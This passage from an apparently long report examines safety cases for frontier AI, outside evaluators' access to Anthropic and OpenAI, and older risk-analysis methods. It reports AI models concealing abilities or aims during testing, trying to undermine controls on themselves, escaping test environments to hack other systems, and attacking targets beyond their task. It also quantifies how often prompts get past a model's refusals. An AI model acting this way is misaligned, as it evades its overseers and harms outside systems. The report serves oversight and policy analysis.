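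The claim about novel attacks is harder to support, because nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim without explaining why the evidence is enough. In the hospital example, that would be like listing the braking tests without mentioning how far the robot can see. The claim is also very strong. A developer could more confidently defend "the chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion is below 1% a year" than "no risk", as long as the regulator finds that limit acceptable.

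Nobody could now honestly complete this template for the strongest models. Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, so the company's case for releasing it had to depend on safeguards. The model's own refusals are not enough. If an attacker tries ten prompts designed to get round them, and each has an independent 8.5% chance of working, as OpenAI's tests suggest, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. A control argument for Astra therefore has to rely mostly on the separate systems that check requests and on limits on who can use the model for advanced security work. It would also have to show that a prompt that gets past the model's refusals is unlikely to get past those systems too.

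### The 2025 study of confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of the cyber template. The fragment had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so to be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component.

If the seven components are independent and each has 99.3% confidence, the chance that all of them hold is 0.993⁷, or about 95%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and 7 × 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. At 90% confidence in each component, which would be good for a judgement about future attackers, the chance falls to 48%. A full case might have 100 components. Each would then need about 99.95% confidence to reach 95% overall, and nobody can judge such things that precisely.

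This result, which seems fatal for safety cases about catastrophic harm, depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that the numbers might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and either would be enough to support the claim. If they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of each argument's chance of being wrong comes from one shared cause, such as a model that hides its abilities in every test, that chance rises to more than 5%. A second argument therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence.

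The percentages express confidence that a safety case's argument is right, just as a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right on 19 of 20 such days can have 95% confidence in the forecast. So 95% confidence in a safety case doesn't mean a 5% chance of disaster. If the argument is wrong, nobody has shown that the system is harmless, but it may still turn out to be.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the exercise worthwhile because it forced them to look for weak points. They propose that developers deal first with the defeaters that would most damage the case, are most likely to prove correct and take the least effort to resolve. They also want outside "red-teamers" to look for flaws in the safety case itself. The calculation of confidence is still "very much a research topic", as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* described it in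 2021.

They also advise developers to present confidence to executives visually where possible, since executives may have little technical background. This advice needs care. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams several yards long and warned of a "false comfort in complexity", and the Nimrod's safety case was approved during a PowerPoint session. A picture could help executives find the weakest part of an argument, but they could just as easily look at the picture instead of reading the argument.

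### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that most published work on AI safety cases is about whether to release a finished model, and the argument is in effect that the testers found nothing wrong. An aerospace engineer argues that an aircraft is safe because of decisions people made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

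Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both this critique and the 2021 paper on the evidence for safety cases. In 2021, he and his colleagues dismissed as a false premise the common objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In the critique, he and his co-authors find that something close to this is now true of frontier AI.

They would start the safety case much earlier. Before training, a developer might decide to remove material about dangerous pathogens from the data, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The case would record each decision, the reasons for it and the risk that remains, and a named person would have to accept that risk. The top claim in their sample case is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They examine two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and a model that conceals its real aims, and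 list controls for each during development, at release and afterwards.

The criticism of timing is persuasive, because some choices are easy to change before training and almost impossible to reverse later. The aircraft comparison is less convincing, because aerospace engineers can calculate how much more load a thicker wing spar will carry, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions would show that the developer had been diligent, but it would be weaker evidence of safety than the same record for an aircraft. The sample case also takes its evidence from published research rather than the history of one model, so it shows how such an argument would be structured more than how strong it would be.

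Their use of ALARP also leaves open how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which somebody has to decide separately. They observe that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe would make the calculated risk seem infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain. But if the possible harm really has no limit, no cost is too high, and the principle would never allow a release.

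Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms an earlier decision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. The two positions overlap, since the York researchers want a safety case to be mainly a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

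### Old failures and new ones

AI companies could easily come to believe that their models are "safe anyway", as people believed of the Nimrod. A company that has released five models without a disaster may expect the same of the next, even though it is more capable than all of them. The earlier releases then provide as little evidence about the new model's safety as the Nimrod's early years did about the safety of refuelling in the air.

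Sign-off is another weak point, because executives may have to approve a long technical argument shortly before a launch date. The Nimrod's project team was under less commercial pressure and still did not read its contractor's reports carefully. Asking whoever approves a case to write down its three weakest points would at least show whether they had read it.

Haddon-Cave advised that the armed forces, whose crews would fly the aircraft, should write safety cases in-house instead of leaving them to the manufacturer. An AI developer that writes the case for its own model in-house is therefore in the position of BAE Systems, not the armed forces. His advice is hard to apply to frontier AI, because customers and regulators know far less about a frontier model than the RAF knew about the Nimrod. But a developer can involve people who see how the model behaves in use, such as the staff who monitor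 misuse and the customers who run it as an agent.

The hazard that destroyed XV230 was numbered and listed, so a careful reader could have found it. The AI problem is harder because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways that mask their own errors. The most dangerous behaviour of a new model may therefore not be on any list, and a reviewer who reads every page could still miss it.

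Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. The Nimrod's safety case described the aircraft as designed and took too little account of its age, but fuel seals take years to wear out. An AI model's abilities can grow without any change to the model itself if a customer connects it to new tools, a hacker finds a better way to prompt it, or a company runs hundreds of copies as a team. An argument that the model cannot complete an attack alone may then no longer hold, even though every test result in it is still correct.

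Suppose, for illustration, that a case has seven essential components, and each has a 2% chance per month of going out of date in one of these ways. After six months, the longest gap that Anthropic allows between its risk reports, the chance that all seven still hold is 0.98⁴², or about 43%. Small monthly risks add up quickly when an argument needs every component. A developer could catch outdated evidence sooner by listing next to each piece of evidence the changes that would invalidate it. Connecting the model to a new kind of tool would then require someone to recheck the argument before the next report was due.

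## Who assesses the AI companies

The people who recheck a safety case must be free to say that it no longer holds. AI developers do most of this checking themselves, and the outsiders who help depend on the developers for access to models and records. Outside evaluators still published several findings in 2026 that were less favourable than the companies' own. But the companies decided how much of the evidence the public saw, and none of the evaluators could stop a release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to keep a model off the market, and it reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

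### Who depends on whom

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, also reviews companies' own risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models and could do little of its work without it.

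METR is also tied to the public bodies that might otherwise serve as a separate check. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, helps fund METR, and METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, support many AI safety groups. Shared funders could influence which questions the field studies, but they are not evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

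People in this small field also know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is correct however honest METR's staff are. The social ties are a reason to suspect bias, but RAND showed that an assessor can depend on its sponsor and still resist it, so METR's published findings are better evidence of whether it is biased.

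### Findings the companies had not reached

In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI models automating AI research. METR had first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to cover them and published both versions with an account of the differences. Anthropic changed its report and readers could compare METR's two drafts, whereas one would expect a sponsor that controlled its assessor to have the assessor's draft changed and the original withheld.

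The next disagreement was about one of Anthropic's thresholds, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In its public risk report for August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

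A difference of 0.03 is far too small to matter when the measurement is this rough. The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but it presented an inconclusive result as falling on the safe side of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered the difference in wording from the public report alone.

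These cases show that METR can contradict a company that gives it access. They don't show what would happen with more at stake, because METR still agreed with Anthropic that the immediate danger was low. A finding that a company should withdraw a profitable model would put more pressure on both sides. A company can also decline to invite a critic back, and an evaluator that expects this may avoid certain questions even if it never changes a draft.

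### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The team's six members have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

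METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

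Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority. The examiners work for the government and the banks cannot remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached this figure. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data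 on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and said it would not be surprised if the overall rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

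Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. According to METR's notice, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, a broader right than the one announced in October. This may be because the work began in August, before the announcement. The next assessment should show whether the narrow categories announced in October limit redactions in practice.

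An earlier review shows why deeper access does not always lead to more disclosure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms, which let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal.

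In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence behind an AI risk assessment. A financial auditor can give a short verdict because accountants largely agree on how to reach one. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders can't judge whether the assessor's method made sense without seeing the evidence. By this reasoning, "METR agrees that the risk is low" is worth much less without the data than "the auditor approved the accounts".

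### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The agreements that followed in November give them less than he promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed subject, and lets the company redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge but plausibly meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

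Apollo Research has the widest subject. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo lists four open questions, such as whether training rewards this behaviour. OpenAI's announcement restates them as claims to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". The work is the same either way, but Nancy Leveson's warning about confirmation bias is a reason to prefer Apollo's questions.

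OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs are missing and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

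METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI and METR chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. The assessment will last six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and pays for computing but not for the assessment. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and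 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see the unpublished results.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its results to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work for OpenAI is still not an outside audit, although declining suggests that the company values its independence.

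Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

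The restriction matters because people inside an organisation often know which records are worth requesting. James Schlesinger's warning that established agencies hide some of their data applies to AI companies too, and employees who can speak freely are one of the few sources for what is hidden. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's pilot will run into 2027, and Transluce's has barely begun, so it is too early to judge these agreements by their results. METR's work with several companies at once is a useful precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it. METR reported that, except where it noted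 otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

### Whether the developers have lowered the standard

Even an independent evaluator could mislead people by using a poor method. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods while keeping its vocabulary. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

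Khlaaf and Myers West first ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the decision to the public and its representatives. He proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. No public body has set such a limit for AI, so developers choose their own thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West think developers justify lax thresholds by citing a race with China and speculative dangers.

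Engineers normally write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit someone else has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework instead used the safety case to set the target. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or given a probability.

Industrial standards are much more specific. Safety Integrity Levels rate a protective system, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. A system at the lowest level may fail 1–10% of the time, and one at the highest only 0.001–0.01%. OpenAI's Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, which would put the refusals alone at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because ordinary requests are easier to handle and OpenAI has other safeguards. But no public authority had decided what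 level all the safeguards together should reach.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most worried about military use. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas AI developers offer general test scores as evidence that a model is fit for many jobs. They report that Israeli forces, when choosing targets, have transcribed and translated intercepted conversations with general-purpose models, which perform poorly in Arabic. Another algorithm estimated how many civilians were near a target from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

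Errors accumulate when one system feeds another. If translation, identification and the civilian estimate are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. A high score on a general benchmark would not reveal this. Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that low military standards would spread to policing and power supplies, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

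They are persuasive about specific uses. An army that buys an AI system to help choose targets can test it for that job. They are less persuasive when they argue against testing for dangerous capabilities in general, which they called speculative in 2025. A year later, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Astra had found previously unreported browser flaws. Astra's discovery also counts against their claim that such models cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. A safety case limited to a model's intended use could easily miss unintended abilities.

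They also describe nuclear power's history too favorably when they say its safety limits came from broad democratic deliberation. For years, the same American agency promoted reactors and assessed their safety.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Some evaluators think they could assess little if they kept their distance from the companies to stay independent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside misses risks for three reasons. A model can do serious harm while the company uses it internally, often long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the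 problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but METR's experience supports the argument. Only someone who had read the private report could see the gap between "less than two" and "roughly two". Access alone is still not enough. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

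Khlaaf and Myers West could accept all this and still object that the evaluators measure risk against limits the companies chose. An embedded evaluator can find out whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, but has no mandate to decide whether that threshold is set at the right level.

### What governments can do

National AI institutes have some of the same limits as private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ public servants, so they don't need a developer's money. But neither institute had the power to block a release when it was created, and both have relied on developers to cooperate. The British institute can still produce unwelcome results, as it did when it found that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 12% of runs. Public funding also doesn't guarantee a different method. Khlaaf and Myers West fault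 the British institute for using the same capability-based approach as the companies.

The European Commission has much more authority. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

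| Assessor | Financial position | Access | Limits on publication | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No payment; free use of models | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic can redact but not veto | None |
| METR at OpenAI | No payment; free use of models | One large training run at first | OpenAI can redact and request delay | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | A company with its own monitoring product | Selected models, records and staff | As above; staff remarks need confirmation | None |
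| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | A few models and internal tests | As above; nothing on internal-only models | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A company with its own analysis platform | The inner workings of models | As above; work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None |
| European Commission | Public money | Legal power to evaluate models | Must protect trade secrets | Can restrict access to the EU market |

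The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

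The companies may be able to argue that the law does not cover what happened. In October, The Next Web reported some lawyers' view that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission, the only assessor with the power to stop a model, could act once a company had put the model on the market. But it might have to leave the earlier stages, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks, to evaluators the company had chosen to let in.

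## Methods designed to catch these errors

An evaluator with full access to an AI company, or a regulator with the power to keep its model off the market, needs a way to tell a sound risk estimate from a bad one. RAND's analysts were circulating lists of their own typical mistakes by 1957. Researchers later turned some of these warnings into procedures, such as testing a plan against many possible futures, scoring experts on questions with known answers, grading the quality of individual numbers, and having someone else check an analytical model. Scoring experts has the best evidence behind it. All of these procedures can fail when everyone shares the same assumption. AI risk assessors have so far adopted them unevenly.

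### The analysts' lists of mistakes

Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote *Ten Common Pitfalls* in 1957. They admitted elsewhere that it began as a "diatribe" against common practices before they softened it and removed the personal examples. Harvey Lynn replied with a satire called "Nine Helpful Hints", which Kahn and Mann liked so much that they planned to print it in their book.

Kahn and Mann thought the worst pitfall was the "party line", a belief that people in an organisation no longer question. RAND had one too. Edward Quade, who ran RAND's second bomber study, recalls in Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968) that studies of strategic bombing long ignored the chance that an enemy would destroy the bombers before they took off. His own team left it out of a 1952 comparison of bombers with missiles, and nobody they briefed objected. A hostile critic is not much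 help if he shares the mistaken assumption, as the Navy did. In 1949 it attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber with every argument it could think of, including that strategic bombing was immoral, but never mentioned this weakness.

Quade's list in that book has 16 pitfalls, and he had fallen into some of them himself. In 1948 he spent months on a mathematical problem about the machine guns in a bomber's tail. Then he saw a test of an early air-to-air rocket, and some days later he realised that by the time the bomber was in service, it would rarely have a chance to fire machine guns at a fighter. The same study unexpectedly found that the number of engines was very important to a bomber's survival. When the team asked about this, it learned that the designers had never specified a number. An artist had added engines because the diagrams didn't look like aircraft without them, and the people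 collecting data had counted the engines in the drawings.

Quade also quotes Charles Hitch on yacht handicapping. Yacht clubs use formulas to handicap boats so that different designs can race fairly, but some owners build freakish yachts that nobody would want except to beat the formula. Hitch expected weapons contractors to do the same if the Pentagon paid them according to an analyst's measure of effectiveness. AI developers who train a model to a benchmark have the same incentive.

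In 1977 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, held a workshop on such mistakes, which led to Majone and Quade's *Pitfalls of Analysis* (1980). It describes a weapons study that set a fixed limit on casualties. Staying under the limit cost $100 million for each additional life saved, when the same money could have saved many more lives in other ways. This is the opposite of the mistake in RAND's 1950 bomber study, which gave the crews' lives no weight.

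The book also repeats a cynical rule that social programmes always have the intended effect if the people running them, or their friends, do the research, and never if sceptics do it. Neither group has to falsify anything. The first group accepts the agency's own data, chooses the period most likely to show an effect, and doesn't look very hard for other explanations, while the sceptics do the reverse.

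Avoiding a pitfall sometimes helped. Officials in New York wanted a computerised communications system to relieve the fire department's workload. The analysts they consulted studied the workload itself and found that the computer would make a negligible difference. But the lists alone did not prevent these mistakes. Quade wrote that the pitfalls look obvious on paper, yet he still found them in actual studies.

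### Robust decision making

Kahn and Mann distinguished statistical uncertainty, such as the scatter of bombs around a target, which planners can include in their calculations, from what they called real uncertainty. Real uncertainty arises because people disagree about the facts or want different things, and no single number will satisfy them all. An analyst who settles each dispute with a best guess may find a plan that is ideal for conditions that do not occur.

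Robust decision making means looking for plans that do acceptably well across many futures. RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), but the idea is older. *Uncertainties in operations research* (1960), a short RAND paper, advised analysts to look for a better option instead of the best way to choose between two unsatisfactory ones.

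1. Analysts start with a proposed plan and list the things nobody can predict with confidence.
2. They use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those things.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan, or design others, to cope with those conditions, and test again.
5. Decision-makers compare the surviving plans and judge whether the remaining dangers are likely enough to worry about.

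The method uses probabilities only at the last step, when people know which ones matter. RAND and the US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a study of the Colorado River that the bureau published in 2012. They found that the water system was most likely to miss its goals if low average flows coincided with a long drought. Water managers can watch for those conditions without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

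Figures from Kahn and Mann's 1957 textbook show how a robust choice can differ from the one with the best average. They compared plans for adding $60 million to the $90 million already spent on defending against bombers. One put all the new money into sheltered airfields, another put it all into area defences, and a third split it between area and local defences. The table gives the percentage that would survive each size of attack. Kahn and Mann gave no odds, so the average uses invented ones of 90% for a small attack, 8% for a medium one and 2% for a large one. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan achieves in the same attack.

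| Plan | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | 66 | 38 | 24 | 62.9 | 2 |
| Split | 65 | 34 | 9 | 61.4 | 15 |
| Area defences | 68 | 32 | 8 | 63.9 | 16 |

Area defences have the best average, by one point. But in a large attack they save only 8%, while shelters save 24%. Shelters are never more than 2 points behind the best plan, so they have the smallest maximum regret. If the odds were 80%, 15% and 5%, shelters would also have the best average, by a tenth of a point. So which plan has the best average depends on odds that nobody knows. Kahn and Mann pointed out that they did not have to persuade supporters of area defences that a large attack was probable, only that it was unwise to assume one would not happen.

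Kahn and Mann also recommended break-even analysis, in which the analyst works out how well a rival plan would have to perform to match the preferred one. People can then judge whether the rival would do that well. They don't have to agree on the exact figures, only on whether the figures fall above or below the break-even point.

Adding a plan that the regret rule rejects can change which plan the rule selects. Suppose a fourth plan would save 90% in a small attack and nothing in a larger one. Its largest regret is 38, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of shelters to 24 and that of area defences to only 22, so the rule now selects area defences. Analysts often avoid this problem by counting the futures in which each plan meets a minimum target, but that count depends on which futures they include.

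Quade raised a different objection in 1968, that a force able to withstand every extreme might cost too much and that building it might provoke the enemy into a larger response. It is also hard to show that robust plans turn out better, because nobody can test different plans over the same century. Users can, however, check whether the search finds a weakness in a plan that the planners had missed. Davis (2010) complained in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, a paper on military modelling, that taking uncertainty seriously from the start still went against common practice in organisations.

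### Scoring experts on known answers

Some decisions need probabilities early. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995, officials had to decide which areas were too dangerous to live in. The scientists advising them combined their judgements using a method from the mathematician Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The method gives more weight to experts who perform better, regardless of their reputation.

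Each expert first answers about ten or more "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts with very low accuracy scores usually get no weight.

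With ten questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's ranges about once. An expert who misses once, and whose middle estimates are too high about as often as too low, gets an accuracy score of about 0.68. A second expert who misses four times, twice in each direction, scores about 0.10. Suppose the second expert's ranges are narrow enough to earn twice the first expert's information score. The weights are then 0.68 × 1 and 0.10 × 2, so the first expert gets about 77% of the influence and the second 23%. With six misses, the second expert's accuracy score would fall to about 0.002, too low for narrow ranges to offset.

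To test the method, researchers hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and check whether the weighted panel does better on the held-back questions than an equally weighted one. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that it did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would happen by chance about one time in five. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that the weighted panel did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Cooke has an interest in the result, but it is still much stronger evidence than exists for the other methods here.

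The method works only if the seed questions resemble the real ones. An expert who knows last year's cybercrime figures well may be no better than anyone else at estimating the damage from an unprecedented attack. Cooke's weighting also only moves influence from one expert to another, so it could not have made the RAND analysts of 1952 consider an attack on bombers on the ground.

### Sensitivity auditing and NUSAP

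Even when the estimates are good, a model's structure can determine its result. The usual check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. Many analysts change one input at a time, which can be badly misleading. Majone and Quade describe a test of Meadows and colleagues' world model, which had predicted a global boom and collapse. Small changes to single inputs hardly affected the prediction, but when a researcher changed several inputs at once, each by less than 10%, the results changed dramatically.

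In 2010, Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used geometry to explain the problem with varying one input at a time. The possible combinations of inputs form a box, with one dimension for each input. An analyst who varies one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the box. With three inputs, the ball fills 52% of the box, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. Nearly all the combinations in which several inputs are far from their middle values lie outside the ball.

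Varying all of a model's inputs together still doesn't test its equations. *Pitfalls of Analysis* gives the example of a study by the research group TEMPO, which found that slower population growth made people richer in all 19 countries it studied. TEMPO called this finding "extremely robust" because it held for widely differing inputs. But its models used a standard formula for output in which adding workers to a fixed amount of capital always lowers output per worker. Adding 10% more workers lowers it by 2.8% if the formula's main parameter is 0.3, and by 4.7% if it is 0.5. No value of the parameter could have reversed the finding, so varying it did not test the finding.

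Saltelli and colleagues proposed *sensitivity auditing* in 2013 to catch mistakes like this. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks who benefits from the result, and checks whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty and whether the model answers the right question. An auditor of the TEMPO study would have started with the formula. The European Commission recommends the method in its guidance on assessing new policies. Most of the evidence for it comes from worked cases, and an audit's findings depend heavily on the auditor, who may share the modellers' assumptions.

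NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), targets false precision. Its name stands for the five parts of a label that should accompany every important number. An invented estimate of damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 200 |
| Unit | Million dollars a year |
| Spread | 20 to 2,000 |
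| Assessment | Probably too low, because it leaves out some kinds of attack |
| Pedigree | Data 1, method 2, validation 0 (each out of 4) |

The pedigree is the most original part, because it grades how people produced the number. *Pitfalls of Analysis* describes an economist who discovered that profits in Austria had risen over a certain period exactly as fast as wages. Austria's statisticians had no data on profits, so they had assumed that profits moved in proportion to wages. A low grade for data would have warned the economist beforehand.

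Dutch officials adopted parts of NUSAP after a scandal in 1999, when Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the national institute for public health and the environment, told a newspaper that the institute's environmental reports relied too much on models and too little on measurements. The institute's environmental assessment agency then worked with academics on guidance for handling uncertainty, drawing partly on NUSAP. But NUSAP's grades are judgements, and averaging them can hide a fatal weakness, as happened with the hamlet scores in Vietnam. So a zero for validation should stay visible however good the other grades are.

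### Formal model review

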